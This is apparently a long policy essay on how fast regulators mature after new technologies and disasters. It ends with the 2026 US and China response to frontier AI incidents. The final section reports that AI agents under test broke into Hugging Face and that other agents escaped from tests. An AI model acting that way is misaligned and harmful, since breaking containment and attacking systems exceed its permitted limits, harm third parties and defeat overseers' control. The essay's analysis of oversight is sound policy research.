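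Röhrlich also records a common objection to the comparison, that governments controlled the dangerous nuclear technology in the 1950s, whereas companies drive AI. I think this is the most important difference for speed. The AEC had its own laboratories and reactors, employed leading scientists, and still owned the fuel that private plants used. It could refuse to supply a plant, and its staff knew as much as the companies they regulated. No AI regulator owns the chips or the models, and the American centre depends on companies to volunteer their models for testing. The AEC still took decades to regulate well, so this difference gives no reason to expect AI regulators to be faster.

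Nuclear regulators also had a narrower danger to study. Karnofsky (2024) notes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that risk assessments of nuclear plants concentrate on accidents that could damage the reactor core, while AI might cause harm in many ways that experts do not yet understand. Even the narrower task took a long time. The AEC commissioned its first full estimate of the odds of a severe accident in 1972. In January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island, the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary. The agency did not encourage broad use of such estimates until 1995.

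Karnofsky thinks mature risk management for AI could also take decades, and suggests that companies publish rough safety commitments early and keep revising them. That would be much faster than the nuclear approach, but revisions can weaken a commitment as well as improve it, as Anthropic's did in 2026.

INPO might be easier to copy than the IAEA, since it needed no treaty and began work within a year or two. But American utilities in 1979 were mostly local monopolies, so a company lost no customers by showing a neighbour how it trained its operators. Frontier AI developers compete directly and treat many of their methods as secrets. The inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill faced the same problem when it recommended a similar body for oil companies, in a chapter titled *Safety is not proprietary*. Utilities also had a financial reason to care how the others behaved, because the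 law made them pay for one another's accidents. AI companies have no equivalent law.

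## How long do new regulators usually need?

Aviation and nuclear power both took decades to become measurably safer, but two industries are too few to show what is normal. The evidence on other technologies is thinner, and most of it covers only how long it took to get a binding rule (the enactment lag).

### The 2013 notes

In *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]*, a forum writer tries to estimate how quickly Western governments respond to new technology. The writer distinguishes regulatory delay, when a workable technology has to wait for permission, from regulatory lag, when people use a technology before regulation catches up. Software rarely needs permission, so the writer expected AI to face a lag.

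There seems to be hardly any compiled data on how long new regulators usually need, because researchers have mostly modelled industries that governments already regulated heavily. Ippolito's 1979 study of car insurance, for example, found that price changes took 11 months in unregulated American states and 21 months in regulated ones. Rough estimates from individual cases are more than five years for high-frequency trading (computers buying and selling shares in fractions of a second), more than six for self-driving cars, and about 30 for computer hacking. Nuclear weapons would have taken at least five years if the early proposals for international control had succeeded.

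The writer concluded that governments respond on the scale of political cycles. Even an AI "takeoff" (rapid progress to systems far more capable than today's) that lasted five years or more could therefore happen without meaningful political control.

The dates behind these estimates are debatable. The notes trace hacking to the mid-1960s, when people learned to make free phone calls by imitating the network's control tones. Congress passed the main federal law against it in 1986, and the first big police operation came in 1990. Those dates give a lag of 20 to 25 years rather than 30.

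The estimate for self-driving cars is six years, from 2005, when several vehicles finished a desert race organised by the American military, to 2011, when Nevada passed its law. Google had lobbied for that law because it wanted clear permission to test its cars, so part of that time looks like delay. The early state laws also did not settle the hardest question, which was who would pay after a crash.

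### Older cases

An explosion on the steamboat *Washington* killed several people on the Ohio River in 1816. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, ten weeks after the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and left about 150 people dead or missing. The law required district judges to appoint inspectors to certify that boilers were safe, but it didn't define "safe". Judges knew little about boilers, and many of the people who did were disqualified because they had a financial interest in building steamboats.

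Explosions continued until Congress passed a second law in 1852. It specified boiler materials and pressure tests, and required pilots and engineers to have licences. Deaths from explosions then fell, but local officials still ran the inspections, and Congress created a national inspection service only in 1871. The first law took 22 years, one that worked took another 14, and a central agency took 19 more.

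American food law took longer to pass. Congress considered its first general bill against adulterated food in 1879 and passed one in 1906, four months after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described Chicago's meatpacking plants. The large packers came to support federal inspection, provided that taxpayers paid for it, because it would restore customers' confidence. For drugs, the 1906 law mostly required honest labels, and in 1911 the Supreme Court held that it didn't cover false claims that a medicine worked. Makers didn't have to show that a new drug was safe before selling it until 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent had killed about 100 people.

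Insurers moved faster than governments on electricity. New York's fire underwriters published rules for safe wiring in 1881, a year before Edison opened his first power station in the city, and they could charge less to insure buildings that complied. The state ordered companies to bury their overhead wires in 1884, but the companies resisted with court injunctions. The city began cutting wires down in earnest only in late 1889, after a lineman died above a crowded street.

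Britain regulated road vehicles too early, with an enactment lag close to zero, and took 31 years to correct the mistake. The Locomotive Act of 1865 set speed limits of four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required somebody to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote these rules for steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, but they also applied to the much lighter motor cars of the 1890s until 1896. Critics blame the Act for Britain's late start in making cars.

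Biologists were among the quickest to respond. In 1973 scientists warned that recombinant DNA, made by joining genes from different organisms, might create dangerous microbes. A group of them called for a pause on the riskiest experiments in July 1974, and about 140 people debated safeguards at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976, about two years after the call for a pause.

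The field was small, nobody was selling products yet, and the agency funded much of the research, so it could withdraw money from anyone who broke the guidelines. Frontier AI companies don't depend on government grants, and no agency has similar power over them. The guidelines applied only to researchers whose institutions took the agency's money, and Congress never made them law. No known epidemic has come from this research, but that may be because the danger was smaller than people feared.

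The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the signal for action on ozone-depleting chemicals to 1974, when two chemists showed that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most spray cans that used these gases in 1978, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the chemicals, in 1987. The report dates the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and Britain adopted its first asbestos rules in 1931.

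### Three lags side by side

The table gives each lag in years, and most of the figures are rounded. The effectiveness lag ends at the first measurable fall in harm, whether or not the rule caused it.

| Case | Start of the count | First binding rule | Enactment lag | Implementation lag | Effectiveness lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | Fatal explosion, 1816 | 1838 | 22 | Under 1 | 15 |
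| Food and drugs, US | First general bill, 1879 | 1906 | 27 | Under 1 | Not measured |
| Electric wires, New York | Insurers' rules, 1881 | 1884 | 3 | 5 | Not measured |
| Asbestos, UK | Credible warning, 1898 | 1931 | 33 | 1 | Over 80 |
| Aviation, US | First powered flight, 1903 | 1926 | 23 | Under 1 | 13–19 |
| Car safety, US | Doctors' call for seat belts, 1953 | 1966 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| Nuclear power, US | No commercial plants yet | 1954 | 0 | 2 | 30 |
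| Computer hacking, US | Free phone calls, mid-1960s | 1986 | 20 | 4 | Not measured |
| Recombinant DNA, US | Scientists' warning, 1973 | 1976, for grant holders | 3 | Under 1 | Not measured |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Chemists' warning, 1974 | 1987 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| High-frequency trading, US | Rapid growth, 2005 | 2010 | 5 | Under 1 | Not measured |
| Self-driving cars, Nevada | Desert race, 2005 | 2011 | 6 | Under 1 | Not measured |
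| **Median** | | | **13** | **About 1** | **About 15 (six cases)** |
| **Range** | | | **0–33** | **Under 1 to 5** | **5 to over 80** |

In the six cases with a measured fall in harm, the three lags total from 20 to more than 100 years, with a median of about 35 years. The median excludes the other six cases, which have no effectiveness figure, so they can't lower it however well their rules worked.

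Estimates of how long regulators take to become effective depend heavily on what people measured. Chlorine from ozone-depleting chemicals peaked in the lower atmosphere around 1994, five years after the Montreal Protocol took effect, but scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only around the 2060s. American deaths per mile driven were about a quarter lower in 1973 than in 1966, when Congress passed the law behind the federal seat belt requirement, but the rate had already been falling for decades. British deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, were still near their peak in the late 2010s because the disease appears decades after exposure. Frontier AI may cause both immediate and long-term harm, since fraud appears at once and a stolen model could stay dangerous for years.

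### Moving the start date

The time regulators took to respond to high-frequency trading depends heavily on the starting date. According to the notes, the practice became possible in 1998, remained marginal until 2005, and became controversial after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. On 10 June, the Securities and Exchange Commission published a rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. The enactment lag is 12 years counting from 1998, five years from 2005, and five weeks from the crash.

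The end date is just as uncertain, because the rule covered everyone who traded shares of certain large companies, not just high-frequency traders. If only a law aimed at those traders counts, the United States still had none in June 2013, the date of the notes, so the lag from 1998 had already reached 15 years.

The median enactment lag in the table is 13 years whether the trading figure is 12 years, five years or five weeks. It falls to five and a half years if we start the aviation lag at the Air Mail Act of 1925 and end the ozone lag at the American spray-can ban of 1978. Both choices are easy to defend.

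### Which cases people remember

Most of these cases are famous because regulation eventually came. Technologies that governments never regulated have no end date, so they drop out of the sample and the average lag is too short. Hazards that officials handled quickly and quietly rarely become case studies, which raises the average, and nobody knows which error is larger.

Hindsight adds to the problem. The European Environment Agency asked experts on particular hazards to date the early warnings. An expert who knows that asbestos killed people can pick out the 1898 warning, but officials at the time had to distinguish it from warnings that came to nothing. According to PreventionWeb, the agency found in a later volume that people had ignored or sidelined warnings until damage was inevitable, although five of the volume's stories showed the benefits of acting early.

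A better sample would include routine, little-known rules. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by GAO, the congressional auditor, comes close. It covers all 58 significant standards that the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued from 1981 to 2010. OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months to finish one. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest about 19 years.

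These figures understate the wait. GAO started counting when OSHA publicly said it was working on a standard, which might be long after doctors or unions had recognised the hazard. It also counted only finished standards, so it left out those on silica dust (begun in 1997), beryllium (2000) and walking surfaces (2003). OSHA finished all three in 2016 and early 2017, and including them would raise the average only to about 98 months.

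OSHA is unusually slow, though. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that it takes 50 percent longer to issue standards than the Environmental Protection Agency, which would put the EPA at about five years, and that the gap with some other regulators is even wider. A quarter of OSHA's standards took ten years or more, and in some cases GAO could not work out why. The officials and experts GAO interviewed mostly blamed extra procedures, shifting priorities and courts that demand a lot of evidence.

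Deadlines seem to speed up standard-setting. A statute or court order set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those took 55 months on average, which implies an average of about 100 months for the other 49. But Congress exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures, and legislators may set deadlines mainly for the standards that are easiest to finish. The EU's deadline for AI standards had less effect, since the committee writing them missed it by 18 months even for the first standard.

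GAO's report also includes a rare measurement of a standard's effect. OSHA credited its "lockout/tagout" standard, which stops machines from being switched on during repairs, with a 55 percent fall in deaths from machinery at ten steel companies between 1990 and 1997. OSHA was judging its own work, and the sample was small and limited to one industry, but half of the cases in the table have no figure.

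### Building the organisation

The median implementation lag of about one year makes regulation look easier than it is. A government can start enforcing a law on the date it sets, but building an organisation that does the work well may take much longer.

GAO (2002) wrote that it "can often take at least 5 to 7 years" to carry out a major organisational change fully and make the new culture last. People often cite this as simply five to seven years. The figure came from successful changes at large public and private organisations, so it is closer to a minimum than an average, and it doesn't describe new regulators. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2007) applied it to that department, which opened in March 2003 with more than 170,000 staff from over 20 agencies.

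GAO put the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) on its list of high-risk government programmes in 2003. By 2019, according to HSToday's *Important Progress Made, But More Work Needed to Strengthen DHS Management*, DHS had met three of the five conditions for removal. GAO narrowed the entry in 2023, but its *Financial Management Systems* (2026) shows that DHS's computer and financial systems were still on the list in May 2026, 23 years after the department opened. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) counted 39 urgent recommendations that DHS had yet to carry out, the same number as in May 2025. In the meantime DHS had carried out five and GAO had dropped two, but GAO had also added seven.

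The department is a poor model for an AI safety institute, which has at most a few hundred staff and no merger to manage. Its long stay on the list doesn't mean that it failed at its main job, since the remaining entry from 2003 concerns management. GAO's more useful finding, from 2002, is that effectiveness usually falls just after a merger, because managers concentrate on the reorganisation and employees worry about their jobs. Congress should expect a similar dip if it moves the American AI centre out of NIST, as the draft Great American AI Act proposed. The experts GAO consulted also agreed that strong leadership was indispensable, and the centre lost two directors in about three months in 2026.

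The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how fast a new regulator can start. Congress created it in July 2010, after the financial crisis, and it opened exactly a year later. In July 2012 it ordered the bank Capital One to refund about $140 million to customers, and by that autumn it had nearly 1,000 staff. The bureau had taken over staff and powers from seven existing agencies, enforced laws that were often decades old, and got its money from the Federal Reserve instead of an annual vote in Congress.

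The bureau started fast, but in February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop almost all of their work. The law that created it and its separate funding were still in place. The American AI centre has neither a founding law nor separate funding, and its staff are learning to test models without settled methods for doing so.

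## Do institutions improve steadily or in bursts after disasters?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened less than three years after the crash of September 2008, and Congress would probably not have created it without the crash. But Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed a similar agency in 2007. The bureau could therefore be used as evidence that disasters build institutions or that years of quiet preparation do.

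### Why policy might stand still and then jump

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out the theory of punctuated equilibrium in the early 1990s. They argued that a government faces thousands of problems, but its leaders can attend to only a few at once. They leave the rest to small groups of officials, legislators and companies who know a subject well and mostly like the existing arrangements. A problem can therefore get worse for years without any response. Once it becomes too urgent to ignore, politicians rush to make up for their neglect.

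*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compares bursts of institutional change to earthquakes. Friction holds two plates in place while pressure builds, and then they slip all at once. The size of the earthquake reflects the accumulated pressure, not a sudden extra push. Similarly, the accident before a new law may be no worse than earlier ones. Air traffic had been outgrowing its controls for a decade before the Grand Canyon collision.

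How urgent a problem must be before governments act also varies. Politicians who are already dealing with a related problem will take up a new one more readily, while a war or a recession can crowd out almost everything else. When a government acts, it often creates a specialised agency, which keeps working on the problem after the public has lost interest. Baumgartner and colleagues find that governments move into a subject more abruptly than they withdraw from it, so a burst of activity tends to have permanent effects.

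John Kingdon's 1984 theory of policy windows explains why most moments of attention lead to no policy change. People must recognise a problem, specialists must have a workable solution, and politicians must want to act, all at the same time. These conditions develop largely independently, so a solution may exist for years before a problem arises that gets it made into law. The window for action may close within months, because attention moves on or people discover what the solution would cost.

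Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which can open a window for policy change. These are sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that the public and officials learn about at about the same time, so officials have no chance to deal with them quietly first. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), he argues that a catastrophe is more likely to change policy if it gets media attention, if many people feel it concerns them, if advocacy groups already work on the issue, and if someone already has ideas for a solution. Expert knowledge alone is not enough. Specialists know that earthquakes threaten parts of the United States outside California, but Birkland notes that the public is much less aware of the risk.

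### The shape of budget changes

The statistical evidence for bursts comes mainly from budgets. Researchers calculate how much each category of a government's spending changed each year, then pool the results. If a government adjusted spending in proportion to thousands of unrelated problems, the changes should roughly form a bell curve, with many moderate changes and almost no huge ones.

Kurtosis measures how far a distribution departs from this shape. It is 3 for any bell curve and rises when extreme values account for more of the variation. A related measure, L-kurtosis, is about 0.12 for a bell curve and is less sensitive to a few outliers. The table gives some of Baumgartner and colleagues' results for the United States, Denmark and Belgium.

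| Yearly changes in | Kurtosis | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Any bell curve | 3 | 0.12 |
| US presidential election results (between elections) | 8.24 | 0.25 |
| Subjects of US laws | 21.02 | 0.25 |
| US budget authority, 62 categories | 66.47 | 0.48 |
| Subjects of Danish bills and government reports | 13.57 | 0.26 |
| Danish government spending | 86.95 | 0.43 |
| Subjects of Belgian laws | 15.51 | 0.29 |
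| Belgian budgets | 57.75 | 0.64 |

All 32 kinds of government and political activity in the study had higher kurtosis than a bell curve, and budgets had the highest L-kurtosis in each country. Most budget categories barely changed in most years. Moderate changes were rare, and a few were enormous. A kurtosis of 66 is possible only if at least one change lies more than eight standard deviations from the average. In a bell curve, fewer than one in a million changes are even five standard deviations from the average.

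Wars do not explain the pattern. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a study of French spending since 1820 that found the pattern almost as strong after excluding wars and foreign occupation. New governments don't seem to explain it either. Of the 27 largest shifts in the priorities that British governments announced in the Queen's Speech, only six came in a government's first year.

The evidence for bursts is weaker for laws than for budgets. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that policy is more prone to bursts when decisions require more steps and agreements. By L-kurtosis, which they consider the more accurate measure, American laws are no more prone to bursts than presidential elections, and slightly less than the subjects covered by the *New York Times*. Ordinary kurtosis makes the laws look much burstier, but it can be misleading. For example, it gives bills introduced in the Senate a score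 of 66, about the same as the federal budget, but bills introduced in the House only 13. The figures for laws also track only which subjects legislators covered each year, so they would not show whether a safety law was strict or weak.

Researchers also disagree about the shape of the budget curve. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, by Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, claimed that budget changes in every country examined follow a power law, a curve on which extremely large changes are rare but never negligible. *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, 2019) retested three American series with a stricter method. It could not rule out a power law, but other curves with many extreme values fitted about as well, and only 48 to 69 observations in each series were large enough to test. The main finding still holds, because all the curves that fitted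 well have far more huge changes than a bell curve.

The choice of measure matters more when comparing governments. *Measure Thrice, Punctuate Once* (Workman and Thomas, 2024) ranked West Virginia's 55 counties on three measures of how abruptly their spending changed between 2012 and 2023. The measures were L-kurtosis, the Gini coefficient (which captures whether change is concentrated in a few years) and one based on fitting a curve to the whole distribution. Switching between the first two moved a county by three or four places on average, but switching to the third moved it by 14 or 15. A claim that one country's institutions develop more abruptly than another's could therefore result from the choice of formula.

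### From budgets to safety institutions

These studies show that governments often change their spending abruptly, but not that disasters cause the changes. Workman and Thomas found some of the most extreme changes in very poor counties, where spending hardly moves until a state or federal grant arrives. Percentages also exaggerate growth from a small base. The researchers had to exclude one rise of 1.4 million percent in a county's capital projects. A new safety institute starts from nothing, so its early budgets will look like a burst even if the government planned them carefully.

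Kurtosis also does not depend on the order of events, so it would not show how much of an agency's growth came from long runs of good years. Jones and Breunig (2007), in *Noah and Joseph Effects in Government Budgets*, call long runs of good or bad years Joseph effects and sudden, flood-like changes Noah effects. The two can occur together. A budget that grows by 3 percent a year will be 81 percent larger after 20 years, which is as much growth as many bursts would produce.

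Baumgartner and colleagues warn that the method might not work for a single policy area, because problems may arrive in bursts. If an industry has a terrible accident every 20 years, a regulator that responds in exact proportion to events will also change abruptly every 20 years. The kurtosis figures would make this regulator look slow and prone to overreaction even though it was neither.

Finally, no study of this kind measures whether harm fell. An agency could improve its methods steadily for a decade on a flat budget.

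### How often does a disaster lead to reform?

Nobody appears to have a reliable figure for how often reform follows a disaster. The best comparative work is *Policy Shock* (2017), a book with ten case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. It describes responses ranging from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to stricter standards and reorganised agencies. But the editors wanted to know how regulation changes after a crisis, so they mostly picked crises that were followed by some change. Their sample therefore can't be used to estimate how often reform happens.

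The final chapter of *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) cites a complaint that hardly anyone has tested whether crises cause regulation, because the idea is so widely believed. It suggests Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy and American mass shootings as possible examples of crises without significant regulatory change. Katrina is a doubtful example, because Congress reorganised the federal emergency agency, FEMA, the following year. Whether that counts as significant reform is a matter of judgement, which is another reason to distrust any estimate of the percentage of crises that lead to reform.

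Some reforms after disasters are significant but badly aimed. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security, whose main concern was terrorism. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, the agency was poorly prepared. The reform had made its response worse, although FEMA's leadership and the state and city authorities shared the blame.

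Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists the factors that separate significant reforms from cosmetic ones. The first is how much the government had already invested in reforms that had stalled. Others include the severity of the crisis, clear villains and victims, a persuasive account of what went wrong, and a public that feels it could happen to them. Several crises in a row also help, because each adds pressure and gives officials a chance to improve their ideas.

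Balleisen adds that the process often takes a decade or more, because working out the causes of a crisis and writing the rules are both difficult. One of his examples is the American response to the financial crisis. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, but five years later regulators had not finished about a third of the rules it required. The burst lasted 22 months, and slow, routine work took up the rest of the decade.

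### The case for steady accumulation

Much of what makes a regulator effective takes time to develop. An inspector learns to recognise a badly run plant by visiting many plants. Statisticians need years of incident reports to tell a trend from chance. Courts clarify vague duties one dispute at a time, and companies learn from the judgments what they have to do. A legislature can double an inspectorate's budget in a day, but the inspectors hired with that money will start as beginners.

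Aviation and nuclear safety both improved gradually, but that doesn't prove that institutions improved steadily. Airlines replace their aircraft over decades, so even a sudden change in design rules would reduce deaths gradually.

Steady work can also address the wrong danger. According to *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* (Bennear, 2017), a congressional inquiry after Katrina found that engineers had designed the New Orleans levees for "standard" hurricanes and not for the most severe storms. More years of building to the same standard would have produced more levees that were not designed for those storms. Regulators learn mostly about common events from routine experience, so somebody has to question the assumptions about rare ones.

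Important reforms can happen without a disaster, and Balleisen and colleagues give the Acid Rain Program of 1990 as an example. Congress had funded a large research programme on acid rain from 1980, and economists had spent years developing the idea of tradable pollution permits, but bills kept failing. They began to advance when President George H. W. Bush, who supported action, took office in 1989. The reform came in a burst after years of steady preparation, once an election had made it possible.

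### Drafts that were waiting

The strongest evidence that preparation matters comes from how laws that people remember as responses to disasters began. The table gives the time from each event to the main rule that followed. Balleisen's presentation mentions all these crises, either as triggers for regulation or as subjects of the case studies. The judgements in the last column are rough.

| Event | Rule | Months | Was a proposal ready? |
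|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous medicine, US, 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | 8 | Yes, a bill from 1933 |
| Thalidomide reports in US press, 1962 | Drug amendments, 1962 | 3 | Yes, a bill from 1961 |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | 17 | Yes, bills from the 1970s |
| Financial crash, 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | 22 | In part |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Safety management rule, 2010 | 6 | Yes, a draft from 2009 |
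| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Full rule on well control, 2016 | 72 | No |
| London smog, 1952 | Clean Air Act, 1956 | 43 | In part |
| Seveso chemical accident, Italy, 1976 | European directive, 1982 | 71 | No |

Rules took between three and 17 months when a proposal was ready and about six years when there was none. This pattern fits Kingdon's theory, but the sample is only eight rules and excludes cases where no rule followed. Legislators also tend to have drafts ready on subjects they understand and partly agree about, and rules on those subjects would probably pass faster anyway.

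The two rules from Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig explosion that killed 11 workers in April 2010, are a better comparison because they came from the same disaster and the same regulator. Officials had already proposed in 2009 requiring offshore operators to run safety management programmes, based on a voluntary industry practice from the 1990s, and they adopted the requirement in October 2010. They did not publish the full rule on well control and blowout preventers, the equipment that had failed, until April 2016. Before then they relied partly on an emergency rule on well design, written within six months of the explosion. So regulators can write a rule quickly without an old draft, but the emergency rule covered much less than the full rule.

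A bill drafted before a crisis also shapes the law that follows, even if it fits the crisis badly. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. The American law that followed strengthened safety reviews and the rules for drug trials. But its best-known innovation, requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked, came from Senator Estes Kefauver's existing campaign about the drug industry and its prices, even though thalidomide's effectiveness as a sedative was not in dispute.

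Reform was slow after London's smog, even though a solution was already available. Campaigners had argued for smokeless zones since the 1930s, and Manchester had obtained the power to create them in 1946. After the smog killed thousands of Londoners in December 1952, Parliament still took 43 months to pass the Clean Air Act, largely because ministers were reluctant. In Kingdon's terms, there was a recognised problem and an available solution, but political support was missing.

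### Mixing the two views

These cases suggest that crises trigger reforms that slow preparation has already made possible. Besides draft laws, that preparation can include permanent expert bodies that investigate crises, like the NTSB in aviation. *Policy Shock* recommends that governments create such bodies so that they don't have to assemble a new commission after each crisis.

Suppose, as a simple model, that specialists produce one useful proposal a year, and that the government adopts proposals only after certain disasters, when it adopts every one that is ready. If these disasters happen at random, once every ten years on average, the law will on average be about ten years behind the specialists. Over a century it will still gain about one measure a year, the rate at which specialists produce them. Doubling the number of disasters would halve the delay, but the law would gain measures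 faster in the long run only if specialists produced more proposals.

In the model, old proposals stay useful, which is reasonable for lifeboats but much less so for frontier AI. If proposals became obsolete after three years, only about a quarter would still be useful when a window opened. The EU's training threshold began to look outdated within a year of the Act's publication, so three years may be too long an estimate for rules tied to a particular technique. Rules about who must report an incident, or who may inspect a company, should last longer. Governments would also rarely be able to adopt every proposal at once during a crisis.

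Researchers could distinguish the three views with the right data. If institutions improve in bursts, comparable disasters should produce comparable reforms whether or not anyone had prepared, and staff skills, data and inspections should barely change between disasters. If institutions improve steadily, their skills, data and inspections should grow at about the same rate before and after a disaster. If the mixed view is right, skills and draft rules should grow steadily, while legal powers should jump after a disaster by an amount that depends on how much had been prepared beforehand.

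Comparing how countries responded to the same disaster partly tests the mixed view. Within four months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany passed a law to close all its reactors by 2022. It already had a phase-out law from 2002, which the government had weakened the previous autumn. France had no such plan, and it kept its reactors running but required extra protection. This fits the mixed view, but France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power and Germany less than a quarter, so they would probably have responded differently anyway.

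A better test would use a list of disasters chosen for their severity, regardless of what followed. For each one, researchers would record which proposals, trained staff and data existed the day before, then check what the government did over the next ten years. Aviation would be a good place to start, because investigators have documented fatal airline crashes in many countries for decades, including the many that led to no changes.

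## Did the AI incidents of 2026 speed things up?

Two shocks in 2026 provide a first test of the burst theory on frontier AI. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that seemed unusually good at finding security holes in software. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and over the following months OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more cases of agents escaping from tests. If shocks make institutions grow, governments should have responded by providing powers, money or staff that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

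### From Mythos to the June order

In March the Trump administration wanted very little oversight of AI. On 20 March the White House proposed that federal law should override state AI laws and that the government should create no new regulators, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents.

Mythos, which Anthropic released only to a small group of partners, changed attitudes within weeks. CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it. In May, when the American testing centre reached its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the Mexican magazine Expansión reported that Mythos seemed to have triggered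 the change of policy.

The White House invited technology executives to watch President Trump sign an order on AI security on 21 May, then cancelled the event. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Twelve days later he signed a nearly identical text without a ceremony. An earlier draft had asked companies for 90 days of early access to their models, while the final order asks for 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

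The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening the government's cyber defences and to set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities. It gave them 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing. It defines covered models only by their cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

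Little of this was new. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the government began testing models before release under President Biden. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, calls the order "a full circle, completed in 17 months" after Trump revoked Biden's. The main change put the NSA in charge of deciding which models need review. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told CBN that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic. Within weeks the government did act against Anthropic. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a 19-day shutdown of the company's frontier models. But officials used existing export controls, which they could have done without the June order.

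Agencies finished the testing framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details when officials prepared to brief them three days later. The White House then kept the framework secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued in September that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules.

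Some secrecy makes sense, since a published test would show attackers what the government looks for. De Mooy suggests copying export controls on encryption, where the key length that triggers a review is public but the assessment methods are classified. A developer could then work out whether the rules covered its model. Currently, the public can't tell what makes a model qualify or whether any company has declined to take part.

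### From Hugging Face to Shenzhen

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The next day Representative Jay Obernolte told a House hearing that the incident "underscores the urgency" of the testing centre's mission, FedScoop reported. His bill to write the centre into law had cleared its committee a month earlier, but Congress still has not passed it.

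The political response came mostly in September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Voters were also pressing lawmakers to slow AI down, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' wording, which differs mainly in that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". The incident channel is the newer part, because the two countries had held talks on AI before. Both texts refer to the "next exchange", which implies an earlier one, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related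 issues* (2026) reported four days before the announcement that negotiators had discussed AI during trade talks. The Biden administration also held AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the trip, Bessent said the dialogue would cover ways to test advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

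On 29 September Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and called it "morally binding". *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from iDNES.cz, lists four commitments in the accord, which are internal controls on what AI can do, internal teams to run them, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. In July 2023 seven companies had promised Biden, also voluntarily, that insiders and outsiders would test their models before release. The new accord goes further by adding the board-level committee.

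Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Six weeks after the signing, the administration still hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

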